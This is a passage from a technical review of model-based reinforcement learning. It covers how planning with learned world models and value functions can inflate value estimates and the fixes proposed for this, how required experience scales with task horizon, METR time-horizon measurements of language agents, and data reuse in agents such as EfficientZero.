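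On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to stand, walk or swing, search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 and harmed MR.Q on all 12, even though MR.Q had the lower dynamics error on 9. The largest difference came on a task where a humanoid has to stand up. Search cut MR.Q's score from 868 to 111 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, although MR.Q's estimates of total reward were off by 4 on average, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2.

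The contrast is less consistent elsewhere. Across five tasks from Gym, an older benchmark, search harmed both agents on three. On each of the other two, it helped one agent and harmed the other. With a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, search raised MR.Q's average score from 0.31 to 0.38.

Chang and colleagues measured errors only at states and actions from the trained agents' own behaviour, but a planner also scores hundreds of sequences that the agent would never carry out. A model could therefore pass this test and still mislead the search. The experiment does show that accuracy, as usually measured, is a poor predictor of whether search will help.

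*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) also reports a navigation task in which the agent with the more accurate predictions crashed more often. An agent with an ensemble of models had a ten-step prediction error of about 0.9 and crashed in 36% to 40% of its episodes. Another agent, with a single model, had an error of about 1.5 and crashed in 12% to 16%.

### How search inflates the value function

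Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way the value function learns. TD-MPC2 and MR.Q both update it towards a target of this form:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from stored experience, and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take next. The policy chooses the stored actions when the agent acts without search, but the planner chooses them when it uses search. The value function then learns from the planner's actions, but its targets depend on $Q(s', \pi(s'))$, its estimates for the policy's actions, which the agent may never have tried.

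Value estimates for untried actions are extrapolations, and choosing the highest one tends to select an overestimate. Suppose two untried actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 12 three times out of four, so it averages 11. The policy learns to prefer the action with the highest estimate, so it drifts towards overestimated actions. Their inflated values enter the targets for earlier states, and the error spreads backwards. The planner scores its candidate sequences with the same value function, which again selects for upward errors.

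An agent without search tends to correct an overestimated value by itself, because it takes the overestimated action, receives less than it expected and lowers the estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example why a planner may not. From one starting point, a single step of lookahead always leads the planner to the best outcome, so it never visits the other outcome and never corrects that outcome's value, which is too high. When it starts somewhere else, where lookahead doesn't reveal the error, the uncorrected value leads it to the wrong outcome.

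Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's value estimates exceeded the rewards its policy actually obtained by 15% for a one-legged hopper with 4 action dimensions, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61.

Those figures describe the policy acting alone. Chang and colleagues also tested the agent with search, and found that adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every environment. Search helped MR.Q on only one of the 17 tasks, the one with the least overestimation. In TD-MPC2, overestimation remained high on the five tasks where search hurt. The link between overestimation and search hurting performance is only a correlation, and part of it may come from how the error is measured. The error is a percentage of the reward the agent obtained, so an agent that fails for any reason has a small reward and a large percentage error.

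Values can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value function to evaluate the actions of a much stronger policy on a dog-running task. After training without search, TD-MPC2 gave nearly the same low value to every episode, good or bad. After training with search, it still underestimated the episodes, but by much less. Search therefore also adds experience of good actions that the policy would not have found. However, the value function is still evaluated on actions outside that experience.

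### Lowering the estimates

The obvious repair would be to compute the targets with search as well, so that they concern the planner's own actions. With a batch of 256 examples, however, each update would need 256 searches. Chang and colleagues instead train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The ten value functions should roughly agree on familiar actions, so taking their minimum changes little. They are more likely to disagree on untried actions, where the minimum removes most of the upward errors. The planner also uses the minimum to score the end of a sequence. The resulting agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with search, the ten value functions and a few smaller changes.

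The ablations, in which Chang and colleagues undid one change at a time, are better causal evidence than the correlation. With two value functions instead of ten, the average score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Keeping all ten but using their mean during planning lowered the average score by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. Using twenty value functions did not consistently improve scores over using ten.

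Giving TD-MPC2 the same minimum over ten raised its score by 0.11 on the humanoid with hands. On Gym the gain was 0.07, which could be chance. Even if it is real, TD-MPC2 would still score only about a third of what MR.Q scores without search, so overestimation can't be the whole reason for TD-MPC2's poor results on Gym.

Training on one task for a million steps took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with ten value functions, and 53 hours with MRS.Q, so most of the extra time went on search. None of the ablations removes search from MRS.Q, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over MR.Q comes from search and how much from the larger ensemble. Chang and colleagues note that they kept TD-MPC2's three-step horizon and tested only continuous control, where actions are quantities such as torques. Their solution may not carry over to long rollouts or to games where the agent chooses from a list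 of moves.

### Keeping the policy close to the planner

An alternative approach prevents the mismatch by training the policy to choose actions like the planner's. Lin and colleagues add a term to the policy's training that penalizes actions the planner would have been unlikely to take. This change requires fewer than ten lines of new code and no extra search, and it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on humanoid tasks. A version that simply copied the planner's actions did almost as well on the two tasks tested.

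*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, an agent whose policy learns entirely by imitating the planner's distribution over actions, much as MuZero's policy learns from visit counts. Like MuZero Reanalyze, BMPC repeats searches on stored situations. It saves the results for reuse and replans only 0.8% of training samples, compared with 99% or more in earlier agents of this kind. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC reached a good score after an average of 90,000 steps, and TD-MPC2 after 360,000. BMPC's policy performed nearly as well alone as with search.

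Wang and colleagues also found that the imitating policy improved performance when they used it to train the value function, but not when they used it only to suggest sequences to the planner. This supports Chang and colleagues' explanation for the harm, even though the two groups chose different fixes.

Chang and colleagues object that imitation chases a moving target. In their measurements, the planner's choices changed much more during training than the policy's did. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, describe a related problem: the stored plans come from many past versions of the planner, so a policy that copies them learns a mixture. They treat the whole family of methods as maximizing

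$$Q(s, \pi) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_p)$$

where the second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from the planner's behaviour $\pi_p$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives TD-MPC2, and a very large $\lambda$ gives pure imitation. Intermediate settings learned faster and ended higher than either extreme, and succeeded on some tasks where both failed.

Chang and colleagues tested the main methods on all four sets of tasks. In the Gym column, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of TD3, an older agent that doesn't search. The other columns show the average reward divided by 1,000.

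| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q is clearly ahead with the most complex body. On Gym, its lead over MR.Q is within the margin of error, and on the Control Suite it scores slightly below MR.Q, which trains in a fifth of the time. BMPC has the best Control Suite score, so neither fix is best on every benchmark.

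The two can also be combined. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) starts from TD-M(PC)² and lowers the value at the end of a plan when the value functions disagree about it. It also uses more observed rewards in the value targets and gives more weight to imitating successful episodes. The score rose from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, though results varied widely between training runs. On a running task, it fell from 852 to 658.

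### Plans unlike the agent's own

MuZero already trains its policy to imitate its search and takes its value targets from observed rewards and search results, but its model still learns only from the games it played. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far that model can be trusted on other plans. They trained 80 agents on three problems: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For each sampled state, they listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the model's predicted total reward for each sequence with the true total.

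The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. At least in the cart and landing problems, a model from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. These errors can limit search because a planner can't find a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

He and colleagues then let the search run without guidance from the policy, and replaced the value function with random rollouts so that success depended on the model. This unguided search worked on the cart problem when it used the true dynamics. With the learned model, it did much worse on that problem and failed completely at landing and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, search with the learned model improved on the policy alone in the cart and landing problems, but not in Breakout. The policy both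 reduced search effort and kept the search among plans for which the model was fairly accurate. He and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to agents with richer training signals, such as EfficientZero's consistency term.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why MuZero plays so well despite its limited model. Tree search scores an action by averaging the values of many imagined states. In Go, the errors in those values went in both directions, so averages over 15 or 30 states were more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, and averaging made no difference. Averaging can therefore remove noise, but not the kind of systematic overestimation that Chang and colleagues found.

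Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per move. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, play kept improving with more search. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the number reached the thousands, possibly because the search reached states where the model's errors had built up.

### Which of these faults scale can fix

More search compute helps little with the problem in the chain. With ten actions and random sampling, taking a thousand times as many samples extends the workable horizon by only three steps. With a better policy, the same increase adds more steps. It adds ten if the policy picks the right action half of the time, and about 66 if it does so 90% of the time. Anything that improves the policy, such as a larger network or longer training, can therefore make longer searches practical.

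Overestimation caused by search looks more like a fault of method than of scale. More experience doesn't reliably correct it, because the planner keeps avoiding the actions whose values are wrong. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, it was far worse for complex bodies than for simple ones. The successful fixes changed how the agent learns. BMPC, with 3 million parameters, outperformed TD-MPC2, with 5 million, on the difficult Control Suite tasks. A larger value network might extrapolate better to untried actions, but none of these experiments varied network size.

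Longer training may widen the gap in the model's accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar plans. He et al. found that the link between unlikely actions and large errors became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied. Keeping the search close to the policy avoids those errors but rules out plans that differ greatly from what the agent already does. To find such plans, the agent needs experience of different actions, which a bigger model trained on the same narrow behaviour doesn't provide.

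## Training length and tasks with delayed results

An agent learns little from trying different actions until it can tell which of them worked. In Pong, it can tell within seconds. The founder of a company may have to wait years, and by then thousands of other decisions have also affected the result. Some forecasters expected AI to master long tasks decades after short ones, because learning from such delayed results would take so much more experience.

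### Why delay adds noise

A reinforcement learning agent tries an action, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes the action more likely if the total was higher than usual. That total also reflects luck and everything else the agent did in the meantime. The longer the agent waits for a result, the more of this noise the total contains.

Suppose an action raises the total by 0.1 on average, and every step until the result adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the result takes $h$ steps, the average over $n$ trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{h/n}$. To bring the error down to 0.05, half the size of the effect, the agent needs

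$$n = \frac{h}{0.05^2} = 400h$$

trials. That is 400 trials if the result comes after one step and 40,000 if it comes after a hundred. Most learning algorithms treat every step of play as the start of another trial, so the trials overlap and the total experience grows in proportion to $h$.

### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra built this idea into a 2020 forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "effective horizon length" is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before researchers can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helps or harms its performance. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her full definition, under which the horizon is longer when results are delayed, when feedback is rare or noisy, when actions have random consequences, and when some important situations seldom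 occur.

Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second, or three to four words of text. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon may be no longer than the sentence.

In her main estimates, the number of training examples depends on the size of the model, and each example lasts for one effective horizon. The compute required therefore rises with the horizon. Since she did not know which horizon to use, she considered three ranges, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* summarizes:

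| Range | Effective horizon | Centre of the compute estimate | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOPs | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOPs | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOPs | 20% |

The remaining weight went to other methods, such as estimating the computation done over the course of evolution.

Going from short to long horizons makes training 100,000 times more expensive. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years. Together, these trends make the size of an affordable training run grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a 100,000-fold increase would delay training by about 13 years. The delay would be longer once prices and spending reached the limits she set. Cotra regarded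 the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. A later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, which would shorten the delay without changing the argument.

### A scaling law that includes the horizon

In 2020 nobody had measured how the amount of experience an agent needs grows with the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman measured this for one artificial task in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), a wider study of how agents scale.

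Game scores rise unevenly as agents improve. In the shooting game StarPilot, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore rated each agent by its "intrinsic performance" $I$, the least compute a network of any size in the same family would need to reach the same score. If an agent used 10¹⁶ FLOPs to reach a score that the best-sized network reaches with 10¹⁵, its intrinsic performance is 10¹⁵.

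With this measure, their results in several games followed the law

$$I^{-\beta} = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (E_c/E)^{\alpha_E}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to each environment. The left side gets smaller as the agent improves. On the right, one term is the shortfall due to a small network and the other is the shortfall due to limited experience. Enlarging the network reduces only the first, so an agent with too little experience stays limited however large its network is.

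To isolate the horizon, Hilton and colleagues turned the recognition of handwritten digits into a game. At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Its answer has no effect on the next digit. The researchers nevertheless had the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, using a discount factor of

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

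With $h = 1$, the discount factor is zero, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With larger values of $h$, each answer also gets credit for rewards it did not influence, and the agent has to learn despite them.

Their theory predicts how noisy the updates become. For a simple learning algorithm, the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the network, is approximately

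$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

$\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task, and the rest comes from misplaced credit. The expression in brackets follows from the discounting. A reward $k$ steps later counts with weight $\gamma^k$, so it contributes $\gamma^{2k}$ times its variance, and these contributions add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{2k} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

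At $h = 10$, later rewards add about twice the variance of the one reward the answer earned, and at $h = 256$ they add about 64 times that reward's variance.

Apart from the small $1/h$ term, the variance is affine in $h$, meaning a constant plus a multiple of $h$. Averaging over $c$ times as many examples offsets $c$ times as much variance, so the experience needed should also be affine in $h$. Hilton and colleagues tested this by counting the interactions needed to label 99% of digits correctly, with horizons from 1 to 256 and networks of many sizes. The counts closely followed straight lines, but the fit was worse for large networks and short horizons, where the count sometimes fell as the horizon grew, probably because of poorly tuned settings.

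The effect of a longer horizon on the experience required depends as much on the constant term as on the slope. If a hypothetical task needs 1 million interactions plus 10,000 for every step of the horizon, extending the horizon from 1 to 100 steps roughly doubles the experience required, while extending it from 10,000 to 1 million steps multiplies it by almost 100. Once the horizon term is much larger than the constant, compute grows in proportion to the horizon, which changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not the exponent. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether any realistic task is in that range.

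The amount of training needed differed much more between games than within the digit test. The best network size grew with compute at a similar rate for digits with $h = 1$ and for a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game. But a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use its compute efficiently. An earlier study of generative models found that small images needed about 20 times as much training as text. Hilton and colleagues suggest delayed rewards as one explanation for the gap between games, but they did not vary the delay in Dota 2, and the two tasks differ in almost every other way.

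### What the law leaves out

The digit game needs no exploration because every answer is either rewarded or not, so the agent soon learns what earns a reward. In a long task, the agent may never succeed by chance. If only one of ten actions is right at each of ten steps, as in the chain that Chang and colleagues studied, random play reaches the reward once in ten billion attempts. Each further step multiplies the number of attempts by ten, whereas a longer horizon in the digit game only adds noise.

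Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that sparse rewards might change the exponents as well as the coefficients. Their theory also assumes that each step is independent of the last, which is untrue of most environments. Their agents learned a policy and a value function from direct experience, without planning or a world model, so the law doesn't describe how much experience EfficientZero would need.

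### A thousand episodes of 20,000 hours

In 2021 Kokotajlo used EfficientZero to argue that long tasks would not take decades longer than short ones. He was replying to the commenter who had compared planning one step at a time with going out to buy cucumbers. EfficientZero's two hours of Atari play amount to about 1,000 clips of seven seconds each, which he treated as 1,000 data points. People spend at most about 10,000 hours on any one task, so he allowed a generous 20,000 hours for each data point of a long task. The total experience is then

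$$1{,}000 \times 20{,}000\ \text{hours} = 20\ \text{million hours}$$

Kokotajlo wrote 10 million, but he was right that this is seven orders of magnitude more than EfficientZero's two hours. He then imagined a project in 2030 that would run \$10 billion of hardware for 100 days, with each unit of compute a hundred times cheaper. EfficientZero needed \$10,000 of hardware for one day, so the project would have 10¹⁰ times as much compute. Seven of those ten orders of magnitude would go to the longer experience, and the other three to a network 1,000 times larger.

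Compute is not the only constraint. Fitting 20 million hours into 100 days takes

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 24} \approx 8{,}300$$

copies of the environment running in parallel at normal speed. But a single episode of 20,000 hours lasts 2.3 years, and no number of copies makes it shorter. The environment would have to run at least 8.3 times faster than real time just to complete one episode in 100 days.

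Even at that speed, all 1,000 episodes would finish on the last day, so the agent would never act on what it had learned from their outcomes. EfficientZero uses what it learns from earlier games in later ones. To run the episodes in 100 rounds of ten, the project would have to complete a round every day, with an environment running 833 times faster than real time.

Video games can run faster than real time, but many of the most important tasks have no simulator. The AI Futures Project gives founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as examples of tasks that an AI can't practise a billion times a day in a data centre. Kokotajlo later imagined a chatbot that learns in real time, talking to each user for months and earning its reward from a satisfaction survey at the end. With a million users, it would collect many survey results, but only a few rounds of them each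 year.

Kokotajlo's calculation leaves out the compute used by the simulator. Hilton and colleagues write total training compute as proportional to $(N + N_e)E$, where $N_e$ is the size of a network that uses as much compute per step as the environment does. If simulating a step took 1,000 times as much compute as EfficientZero uses per step, the longer experience would use the entire budget, leaving no compute for a larger network.

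It is also doubtful that 1,000 data points would still be enough. The digit test offers Kokotajlo some support, because the experience the agent needed grew no faster than the horizon, so it did not need more horizon-length stretches. But the task stayed equally hard. In Hex, a slightly larger board barely lengthened the game but took 7 times the compute to master. A 20,000-hour project requires many more skills than a seven-second stretch of Atari, and 1,000 final results provide very little information for learning them.

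The larger network would need even more data. If the best size grows as $C^{0.5}$, as it does for language models, a network 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times as much experience. The project would then need 10¹³ times EfficientZero's compute, a thousand times more than it has. A large network can partly make up for missing experience, but Hilton and colleagues' fit for StarPilot suggests that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same score.

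Kokotajlo called his argument crude and noted that it has to work for only one dangerous task. A task with a simple winning strategy and a fast simulator that needs little compute might meet his conditions. For other tasks, the design would have to work with much less experience per unit of horizon.

### How an agent can shorten the horizon

A chess player who wins a queen knows that the move was good without waiting for checkmate. A value function gives an agent the same kind of early feedback, which avoids the noise of distant events but introduces error from the function's estimate.

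Hilton and colleagues switched this shortcut off for digits but left it on for StarPilot and similar games. In those games they used a discount factor of 0.999, which by their formula gives a horizon of about 2,000 steps. They also applied a factor of 0.95 per step, which made the algorithm rely increasingly on value estimates. Using the product of the two factors in the same formula gives a horizon of only about 38 steps.

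The agent still has to learn its value function from real outcomes. EfficientZero made about 100,000 decisions in its two hours, so a 20,000-hour episode at the same pace contains a billion. If each value target looks five steps ahead, information about the final result has to pass through 200 million estimates to reach the first decision, and any systematic error can build up along the way. MuZero's Atari discount causes a more basic problem. A reward 1,000 decisions away counts for 5% of its value, and one 10,000 decisions away for less than a trillionth. Running EfficientZero for longer would not change this discounting, so it would need a discount factor much closer to 1, or much longer steps, to give significant weight to results that arrive after years.

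A world model can also shorten the horizon, because it learns from feedback at every step. Kokotajlo's 20 million hours would contain only 1,000 final results but about a trillion examples of what happens next. Once the model is accurate, the agent can return to an imagined situation, change one action and keep everything else the same. Almost all of the 400$h$ trials in the example served to average out unrelated events. If the model is deterministic, a single pair of imagined futures can replace them.

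Planning by simulating delayed consequences works only if the model stays accurate until they appear, and the planners that Alrasheed and colleagues tested could reliably rank actions over a few dozen steps at most. Imagination training avoids some of this difficulty because the model only has to be accurate over short stretches, which a value function can connect. Dreamer 4 used this method to learn Minecraft tasks that take over 20,000 actions.

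Pretraining shortens the horizon by giving the agent skills before it faces delayed rewards. Hilton and colleagues, who trained every agent from scratch, estimate that even an infinitely wide network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 play as a person to reach the same level, but they expect a smaller gap for pretrained networks. They also suspect that the relevant delay is the one for whatever the agent is currently learning. For example, a beginner at a battle game first learns to hit a target, where feedback is immediate, and only later works on strategy, where feedback is slow. An agent that can already hit targets can use its limited number of long episodes to learn strategy.

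The commenter in the 2021 exchange doubted that recorded examples would supply every skill. For example, finished essays are plentiful, but they don't record how the author worked out what to write. A network trained to reproduce them might learn the conclusions without learning how to reach new ones. Hilton and colleagues' agents had neither pretraining nor a world model, so we can't tell from their law how much either would reduce the experience an agent needs.

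### What long tasks by language agents show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has tracked the length of tasks that language models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5, added in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

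*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

Progress so far counts against the forecast Kokotajlo disputed, that long tasks will come decades after short ones. Measured in subjective seconds, a horizon of a few hours is already within Cotra's medium range, for which her estimate centred on 3 × 10³⁴ FLOPs, hundreds of millions of times more than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. The comparison is loose, because she was estimating the compute needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, rather than one that passes METR's tests.

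A time horizon also differs from an effective horizon. METR explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the AI acts. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The time horizon also does not measure how late feedback arrives. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A programmer can run the code after every change, so a day's work may contain hundreds of results that each arrive within seconds.

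Language agents seem to complete long tasks by linking many short steps, which they plan and check in writing. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models such as GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes when they must answer without written reasoning, and that figure has doubled only about once a year. They learned most of the component skills from text prediction, which gives feedback on every word. Their success is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle long tasks without practising each one thousands of times from start to finish.

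The success of language agents is weaker evidence about EfficientZero's design. These agents do not search a separate world model or score imagined states with a value function, so their success isn't evidence that predictions or value estimates stay accurate over a billion steps. METR's time horizons also don't account for how much training each model received or how long its training tasks were, so they can't be used to tell whether the experience needed grew in proportion to the horizon, as it did in the digit test.

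Horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would square the success rate, to 21%. The smaller drop suggests that agents recover from some mistakes, or that longer tasks are easier per hour. The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

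In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success and estimates horizons of about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, more than 30 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, whereas an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster.

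Tasks with slow or unclear results remain harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Training models for this work is difficult because an evaluation's value may become clear only after researchers have used it for months. Models still improved at it within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" by METR's grading.

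## Data: real experience, replay and video without action labels

Agents need more experience for long tasks, but a planner also depends on what that experience contains. A passive predictor, such as a video generator, only has to learn what usually happens next, whereas a planner tests hundreds of action sequences in its model, most of them bad, and its search favours any that the model scores too highly. The training data must therefore include bad actions and their results.

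Suppose a driving model learns from 1,000 recordings of a car approaching a red light, and the driver brakes in every one. The model can predict them all by learning that cars stop at red lights, without using the pedal input. If a planner then simulates accelerating, the model predicts that the car will stop anyway. Another thousand recordings of the same kind would not correct this, but a few in which the driver brakes too late might.

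Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, saw something similar when a person tried to build a wall inside Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player never built. For their own model, Dreamer 4, they trained the policy on the half of the clips that showed a player completing a task. They trained the dynamics only on clips drawn evenly from all recorded play, because training them on the successful clips would have made the predictions too optimistic.

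Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that a model can't learn the reward for an action that never occurs in its data, which limits how much search can improve the policy. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, avoided this problem by letting the planner consider only arm movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because large movements were rare in their recordings.

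### Two hours of play, used hundreds of times

EfficientZero reached a mean score of 194% of the human level and a median of 109% after 100,000 steps, or two hours, of play per Atari game. DQN, an older agent without a world model, needed 500 times as much play to reach similar scores, a mean of 220% and a median of 96%.

"Human-level" here refers to the median, and results varied widely between games. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it reached about 1,430% of the human level, which pulls up the mean. Learning more from the same two hours of play does not help if they contain almost no rewards, and in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, EfficientZero reached 0.1% of the human level.

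The settings in Ye and colleagues' appendix show how heavily EfficientZero reuses its experience. It trains for 120,000 updates and draws 256 stored positions for each, so the average position serves as a starting point

$$\frac{120{,}000 \times 256}{100{,}000} \approx 307$$

times. The original MuZero drew each position 0.1 times on average, which means that it never trained on most of them. In the first version of MuZero Reanalyze, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised this to 2.0 and cut the weight of the value error to a quarter to prevent overfitting.

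EfficientZero can learn from the same position so often partly because reanalysis keeps updating its training targets. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the new targets can be better than the old ones because the network has improved since the agent played the game. EfficientZero uses a new search to compute the policy target for 99% of its data and the value target for all of it.

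The consistency term, EfficientZero's extra training signal for the world model, was even more important. Ye and colleagues tested its effect by training a decoder to turn latent states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen with or without the term. But the search can use only states that the model has predicted, and the decoder could recover the basic picture from those only if the model had trained with the term.

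Removing the consistency term cut the median score from 109% to 34%. Without the predicted sum of rewards, the median was 55%, and without the correction for stale data it was 84%. In the game Up N Down, uncorrected value targets had an error of 0.66 for the oldest stored games and 0.44 for the newest. The correction reduced these errors to 0.57 and 0.40.

### How much new experience reuse can replace

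Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues measured the exchange directly. They trained MuZero on 57 Atari games with the same number of updates and searches each time, and varied only how many of the searches started from new play and how many from stored play. The shares for the two larger budgets in this table follow from the constant total:

| Frames of new play | Targets from stored play | Median score | Mean score |
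|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 99.5% | 127% | 451% |
| 200 million | 95% | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 2,000 million | 50% | 1,332% | 4,094% |

Cutting new play from 2,000 million frames to 200 million lowered the median score by about a quarter. Another tenfold cut lowered the remaining score by seven-eighths. In Ms. Pac-Man, where Schrittwieser and colleagues tested more settings, each equal gain in score required several times as much data as the one before. Reanalysis can therefore replace much of an agent's new experience with a modest loss in score, but the loss grows steeply as it replaces more.

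In the extreme case, the agent learns only from recordings and never plays. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on recordings of DQN playing, with 200 million frames per game, and it matched or beat DQN in 44 of 46 games. Increasing the share of recordings used from 1% to 10% raised its score from 252 to 486 in Breakout and from −16 (near-total defeat) to +16 (a clear win) in Pong.

A common reply to EfficientZero's result is that it partly replaces data with search, and the search counts support this. EfficientZero ran about 100,000 searches to choose its moves. One new search for each position it drew in training would add 30 million, and the true number is higher because the value targets need searches too. These repeated searches are the main bottleneck in EfficientZero, which trains for seven hours on four GPUs to learn from two hours of play.

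Using more computation in place of experience explains only part of EfficientZero's gain. When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero Reanalyze with EfficientZero's settings, its median score was 23%. MuZero Reanalyze also repeated its searches on old positions, so most of the improvement came from learning more from each step. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how hard experience is to collect. An Atari emulator generates play very easily, so a developer who only wants a high score might do better to collect more. A robot needs an hour to collect an hour of experience, so spending several GPU-hours to learn more from it can be worthwhile.

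### Where reuse stops paying

Training too many times on too little data leads to overfitting, where a network memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw this when they trained MuZero to swing up and balance a pole from only 40 recorded episodes. The score peaked at 594, then fell to 343 by the end of training.

An agent that collects its own data also tends to overfit to its earliest experience, which is called primacy bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to the replay buffer filling gradually, which gives early steps more chances to be sampled. With EfficientZero's settings and uniform sampling, a position recorded at step 2,000 would be sampled about 1,050 times, and one recorded at step 90,000 only about 80 times. The early positions come from the agent's worst play. Without the 20,000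 extra updates that EfficientZero makes after it stops playing, the position from step 90,000 would be sampled only 27 times.

Heavy reuse can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is units that stop responding. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and examples that produce a zero output don't correct the unit's weights. If an update makes a unit's input negative for every example, the unit contributes nothing and can't recover by itself. The same survey describes experiments in which such units accumulated throughout training, and others in which standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates on a changing series of tasks.

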